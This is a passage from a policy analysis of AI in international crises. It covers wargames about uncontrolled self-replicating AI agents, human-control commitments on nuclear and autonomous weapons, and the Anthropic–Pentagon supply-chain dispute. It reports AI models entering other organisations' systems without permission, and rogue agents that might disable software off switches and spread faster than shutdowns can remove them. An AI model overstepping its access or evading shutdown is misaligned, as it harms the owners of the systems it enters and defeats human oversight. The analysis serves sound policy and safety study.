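| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Partner whose rapid help is needed |

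The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. If the president sent forces towards Taiwan and then learned that an AI agent was to blame, the United States would urgently need help from a government it had just threatened. If the United States instead assumed an AI agent was responsible and shared details of its damaged networks with China, it could be helping the attacker.

Some steps made sense whoever was to blame. The players listed protecting military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A president who was unsure of the culprit could start with these and put off confronting anyone. But the players moved towards more aggressive action because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, so they might not have waited long.

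The exercise made attribution easier than it would probably be in a real crisis. After one imaginary week, the players learned of a single, definite cause. Real evidence could support several explanations. For example, a Chinese company might have built the agents and then lost control of them, or a government might have released them on purpose and denied it. The players asked for ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an attack. Whoever supplied that information would greatly influence the president's choice.

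Milder incidents have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have acted sooner to prevent this (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has reported an incident of its own.

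If one of these models had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that no American had ordered the intrusion. The best evidence might be the company's records, which the Chinese government would have little reason to trust. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment, people were also more willing to retaliate for an accident when the adversary's weapon used AI.

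### The public and the pandemic

The players discussed the public in only two of the four sessions, though advisers might be expected to do so often if leaders answer mainly to domestic politics. In the first turn, they wanted to prevent a panic that might interfere with their plans. In the second, some suggested that citizens might have to destroy machines the agents could use, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed.

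The players seem to have treated the public mainly as something to manage, and Smith and colleagues do not report any discussion of whether voters would punish the president. This is only weak evidence that domestic politics is unimportant. Nobody played the president, who has the most to lose politically, and most players had never held government office. Two hours was also a short time to deal with the attack, let alone its political consequences.

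*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of ten exercises with 119 players. In this scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The players disagreed about whether AI had transformed biological weapons or only made existing methods more effective. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or act against the people who might misuse them, and what would justify escalation. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

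The pandemic differs from the cyberattack because punishing the people responsible would not stop the virus. A government might still threaten others that were seeking similar weapons. Fearon thinks the spread of dangerous weapons to individuals and small groups is a more serious threat than conquest by a state with AGI, and that governments may have a strong common interest in preventing it. The Viral Uplift exercise suggests that cooperation could be hard, since some of those governments would be trying to get the weapons themselves.

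None of these exercises can show that people would decide a real crisis, because RAND assigned the decisions to human players. The format has no role for an AI system that could act without the committee's approval, or for a president who ignores the committee. RAND designed the exercises to find out what information, tools and plans a government would need. It also made loss of control a premise of Robot Insurgency, so that exercise provides no evidence of how likely such a loss is.

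The exercises are better evidence about what human decision-makers might be unable to do without AI. In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, at least some players thought defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI. Those defences might need an automatic mode for fast attacks, like the missile defences on warships.

### When leaders cannot stop the harm

A deterrent threat can work only if the other side understands it, has something to lose and can hold back. The agents in Robot Insurgency had no known motive and did not communicate. Some players wanted a psychological analysis of the agents before trying to talk to them. But even if an agent negotiated, it might be unable to stop its copies on other machines.

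Leaders would then have to stop the agents by force, and stopping most of them might not be enough. Suppose an agent is running on a million machines, and a shutdown removes 99% of the copies. If the remaining 10,000 double in number every day, there will be more than a million again within a week.

The players doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. The government would first have to know which machines were in use and which were at risk. It would also need help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an agent that controlled a machine might disable a software switch. Shutting down water or power systems to protect them could also hurt the people who relied on them.

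More drastic options carried their own risks. The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. If the United States used such a weapon in another country or near its forces, that country might reasonably take it for an attack. In one session, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's communications, so a president might struggle to explain the action to anyone.

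Leaders could lose the power to stop the harm but still control escalation between their countries. A president who could not remove the agents from American power stations could still decide whether to blame China, move warships or call Beijing. In the exercise, players worried that other states would take advantage of the chaos and asked for ways to deter those states. Ordinary deterrence would still matter for that purpose, though it was useless against the agents.

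So the view that leaders decide is more convincing for relations between governments than for the incident itself. But it assumes that the two governments can communicate and still control their own forces. If the agents had taken over weapons that could reach another country, leaders might no longer be able to contain the crisis. Mueller thinks an AI system is unlikely, at least in the near term, to gain control of military forces on a large scale and start a war.

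### The labs' cryptography research

A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 showed how much companies may know before governments do. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. The dispute involved a capability that another government might well fear or want to steal, though it was not an international crisis.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They spoke to officials from agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign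 intelligence and protects sensitive US government systems.

The administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks before the news came out. The NSA reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

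The public learned of the problem in a confusing series of announcements. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for a faster switch to those same standards, citing other discoveries that companies had reported privately. In a second statement that day, the government said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that Bitcoin's price plunged.

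On Saturday 5 December, the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

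The statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP read this as apparent confirmation that the companies were still testing their models on encryption (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Continued testing would not prove that the companies refused the NSA's request, since a small team working with the NSA could be doing the tests.

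The companies had considerable discretion. They chose to investigate what their models could do to encryption, and they knew the results first. If they had kept quiet, officials might have learned of the weaknesses much later. The government influenced what the public heard and when, but no published account mentions a legal order to stop the research.

The government may have more control over the companies than this suggests. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the official review of models before release as voluntary. But a company might find it hard to refuse a request from an agency that can informally delay its products. If VandeHei is right, outsiders, including foreign governments,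 cannot easily tell whether the company or the government made a particular decision.

Suppose Beijing feared that American companies would soon be able to read its encrypted messages. It would have to decide whether to steal the research, sabotage it or speed up its own encryption upgrades, without knowing how far the work had gone. A promise by the US president to halt the research would reassure Beijing only if it believed that the companies would obey.

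The episode also suggests that RAND's players may have paid too little attention to the public. By the end of the week, a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food, although no one has reported a bank account being broken into by this method. Officials facing real casualties would probably have to spend much more time dealing with public fear.

### Preparing decisions in advance

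Governments could make some of these decisions before a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. They think competition between the United States and China makes strong global rules on AI almost impossible now, but that a serious crisis might briefly make governments willing to agree. They therefore want governments to have workable plans ready.

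One proposal is to draft treaties now and keep them until they become politically possible. The drafts would fix the main obligations but let governments adapt other parts to the crisis. They would also include red lines, such as a level of AI risk that all sides agreed was unacceptable. A US-led draft on limiting hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

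Wilkinson and colleagues also want national emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. A government could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and contact other countries. The powers would be subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. As with automated weapons, this would save time but shift part of the decision to whoever wrote the conditions. A false report that met those conditions could set off a shutdown before a leader had questioned it. Automatic powers therefore seem safer for measures that are easy to reverse, such as a demand for data, than for cutting off a power grid.

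For technical control, the paper recommends that developers build in "kill switches", which shut down or pause a system, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous. It also recommends giving government AI safety institutes formal roles in crises and forming rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries. Companies would set up emergency channels to governments and one another, because they hold most of the information about how their systems behave and fail.

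Under other proposals, countries would share intelligence, investigate together and jointly announce who or what was responsible. Leaders would also have private back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions wanted a similar link with China for dealing with a rogue AI agent. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

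Joint attribution may be the hardest of these to achieve between rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues cite COVID-19 as a warning, because arguments about the virus's origin made cooperation harder. They expect crises to produce durable rules more often when they harm all the major powers and nobody can easily blame one of them. A cyberattack that Americans at first attributed to China would be a poor basis for cooperation, even if investigators later cleared China. Allied governments could still investigate together, but Beijing might dismiss their findings unless its own experts had seen the evidence.

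Emergency powers and kill switches also work best within one country's borders. The US government could give itself the power to order an American company to shut down a model, but it could not order a Chinese company to do so. If the dangerous system ran on Chinese servers, the US president would have to persuade China's leaders to shut it down, or decide whether to attack the servers.

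## What laws and agreements reserve for humans

Governments can also agree before a crisis which decisions people must make. Several have made such promises, mostly about nuclear weapons. The exact wording of these promises matters, because a government that promises only that a person will decide whether to launch can still let software interpret warnings of an attack.

### Nuclear weapons

In a 2022 paper submitted to the United Nations on how nuclear states should behave, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. But its promise is the broadest of its kind, because "informing" a decision should include the warning and advice a leader receives. The three governments did not say which actions they consider critical.

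The US State Department put almost the same words into a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but dropped them from the final version, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is not legally binding, and it does not cover how a leader learns of an attack or who draws up the options.

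The next month, the United States put a related policy into law in section 1638 of its defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the way weapons work, the checks that an order really came from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires "positive human actions". Under that principle, somebody has to act to carry out the order, and failing to object is not enough. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", a form lawmakers use to express an opinion. The policy goes a little further than an opinion, but it is not a criminal ban.

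In July 2024, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed an amendment with broader wording, which would have made it US policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions (Congressional Record, 2024). Section 1638 covers executing those decisions but not informing them. Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the section, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

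Congress has written firmer rules on other nuclear questions. The fiscal 2026 act made a minimum of 400 intercontinental missiles a permanent part of the US Code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Section 1638, by contrast, would not stop the air force from using software to assess missile warnings unless the project affected one of the safeguards.

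Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system, has given no comparable pledge. Putin had an opportunity to give one on 19 November 2026, when he met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The full text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

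### Conventional weapons and other military AI

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack, so a commander might satisfy the rule by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then letting the weapon find targets by itself.

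Under the 2023 version of the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

US policy therefore does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to a Congressional Research Service primer summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Section 1066 of the FY2025 NDAA*. A defence secretary can also revise the directive without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have paid some attention to it, and the Institute for Law & AI counts a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable AI measures in the fiscal 2026 NDAA.

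In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed. Another Senate bill, S. 4697, would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The word "or" could make this definition much broader than the Pentagon's, which covers weapons that both select and engage targets and so excludes a system that only picks them out.

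The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Governments that endorse it accept a list of good practices, such as testing systems thoroughly, training the people who use them and being able to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. They do not promise to leave any particular decision to a person.

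### The US-China talks of 2026

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

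Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI at the summit, and that they had mostly discussed his decision to call the technology "super intelligence", according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent in one country breaking into computers in the other. Each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

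In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

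Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Bessent went further in a television interview that day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

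A promise to involve people in every military decision that AI makes would bar a drone from choosing a target on its own, but a promise to involve them only in launching a major operation would allow a president to order a war and let machines choose every target. "Involved" is also weaker than "decides", since an officer who watches a screen is involved.

It is unclear which version Xi accepted, if either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's account, in which Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had used similar words at the White House in September, so they are poor evidence of a new agreement on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed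 to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

### Which stages of a decision the texts cover

The table compares the texts by the parts of a decision that each one covers.

| Text | Form | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-British-French paper, 2022 | Political promise | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are "critical"; all non-nuclear decisions |
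| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Pentagon rule | Weapons that select and engage targets | Cyber weapons; intelligence and planning software that is not part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political promise | Good practice for military AI in general | Which decisions people must make |
| Biden-Xi understanding, 2024 | Political promise | Choosing to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice; all non-nuclear decisions |
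| Section 1638, 2024 | Policy in US law | Carrying out a president's nuclear order and checking that it is genuine | Warning and advice |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Spoken, and described in detail only by US officials | Human involvement in "major" military actions | What "major" and "involved" mean |

Human control over nuclear launch is the best protected, at least in the United States, where all three nuclear texts and the Shenzhen understanding apply to it. Only the 2022 paper clearly covers early warning and intelligence advice, and China has not joined it. Yet the Pentagon is already exploring AI for early warning, as Agahi describes.

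Human control over conventional strikes has much weaker protection. At Minab, people reviewed the target and commanders approved it, so the strike would have satisfied either version of Bessent's promise. None of these commitments covers the false report about the Chinese ship, because the chatbot was not part of a weapon and had nothing to do with a nuclear launch. The Political Declaration's advice on testing and training applies to such a chatbot, but it would not have required anyone to check the report.

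Almost no law or agreement reserves decisions about cyber operations for humans. The incident channel might help two governments after an AI agent broke into a foreign network, but it would not require a person to approve the intrusion.

### Why nobody can easily check

American and Russian inspectors used to check compliance with arms treaties by counting missiles and warheads. Software is much harder to inspect. Suppose two command centres have the same screens and an officer on duty, but one system waits for the officer's approval while the other acts after 30 seconds unless the officer objects. The difference may be a single setting, which a government could change after the inspectors left.

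A government could let its rival examine the software, but the rival would learn the software's weaknesses and still not know whether that version was the one in use. Outsiders mostly have to rely on indirect evidence, such as spies' reports, exercises and purchasing records.

Promises about advice are even harder to verify, because a government may not know whether it is keeping them. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials discovered that a chatbot was behind the report only when they re-examined it. Shanahan wants US leaders to require officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. That would help a government check its own conduct, though it would depend on honest analysts and on every agency keeping track of its AI use.

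Suspicion can do harm even if every state complies. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a state is reducing human control over its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. A promise that nobody can verify does little to remove that belief.

### Do unverifiable promises help?

Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. On this view, the understanding changed nothing and may have done some harm by drawing attention to the least likely danger. Officials can cite it as progress while AI spreads through the systems that produce warnings and advice.

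Leaders have also repeated grand promises without acting on them. In January 2022, the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. The next month, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin raised the alert level of his nuclear forces.

A promise can be useful even if nobody wants to break it today, because leaders' views may change, especially if they come to fear that a first strike could destroy their forces. An official who opposed automation could then cite the existing commitment, and an official who supported automation would have to explain why the country should abandon it. This advantage seems modest but real.

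Domestic law probably helps more than a promise to a rival. Section 1638 gives members of Congress a standard to cite when they question generals or decide whether to pay for a new system. But Congress can change the section in any later defence act.

Rules also affect how militaries build equipment and train people. If a military requires a person to act before a weapon can fire, engineers build that step into the equipment and officers practise it for years. Removing the step would then require new equipment, tests and training, which takes longer than changing a leader's mind. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US nuclear forces, told senators in 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Such statements are not binding, but a general's subordinates tend to plan around them.

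Automation bias could make these habits less useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits. Liao also thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. Governments would need such scenarios to write better limits.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, says dialogue between rivals could also help each side understand the risks and build some confidence, although the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship now allows. An incident channel can work even if neither side trusts the other's promises about human control, as long as each takes the other's messages seriously.

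These commitments are likely to matter most for nuclear launch in the United States, where law, training and leaders' own wishes all favour human control. They matter least in countries such as Russia, North Korea and Pakistan, where the temptation to automate may be strongest and which have not joined any of the promises about AI and nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a limit on fully autonomous weapons that US law does not impose. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. US policy allows autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon's wording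 would have permitted them.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon's main argument was also about reliability. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that officials said commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The officials did not accuse Anthropic of secretly tampering with Claude.

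Much of the dispute was about who should have the power to stop a military operation. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, which is a good reason not to let a supplier overrule commanders during a battle. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Instead, the government tried to keep Anthropic out of all defence work.

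In late February, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply chain risk. His formal decision, issued on 3 March, barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts, including those held by other contractors. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

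| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Date of ruling | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

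In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no basis to believe the company would sabotage its own model. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that her ruling is still in effect.

The court in Washington asked only whether the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was reasonable. The judges did not dispute that Anthropic meant well, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court was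 persuaded by Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and by Anthropic's assertion that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. The court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its speech.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the law allows the government to exclude.

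The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are safe or lawful. The rulings could affect human control, because other AI companies may now hesitate to set limits of their own. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument in October in a filing supporting Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also called the process a sham, because Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he formally made it.

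Administration officials rejected a company's ban on fully autonomous weapons in February and praised human involvement in military decisions in November. These positions could both follow from the view that people should stay involved and that the government, not a supplier, should decide how. But leaving that decision to the government means the limit on conventional weapons depends mainly on Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth has the power to rewrite.

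On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, though other federal agencies may still use it. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could buy from a rival that accepts "all lawful uses".
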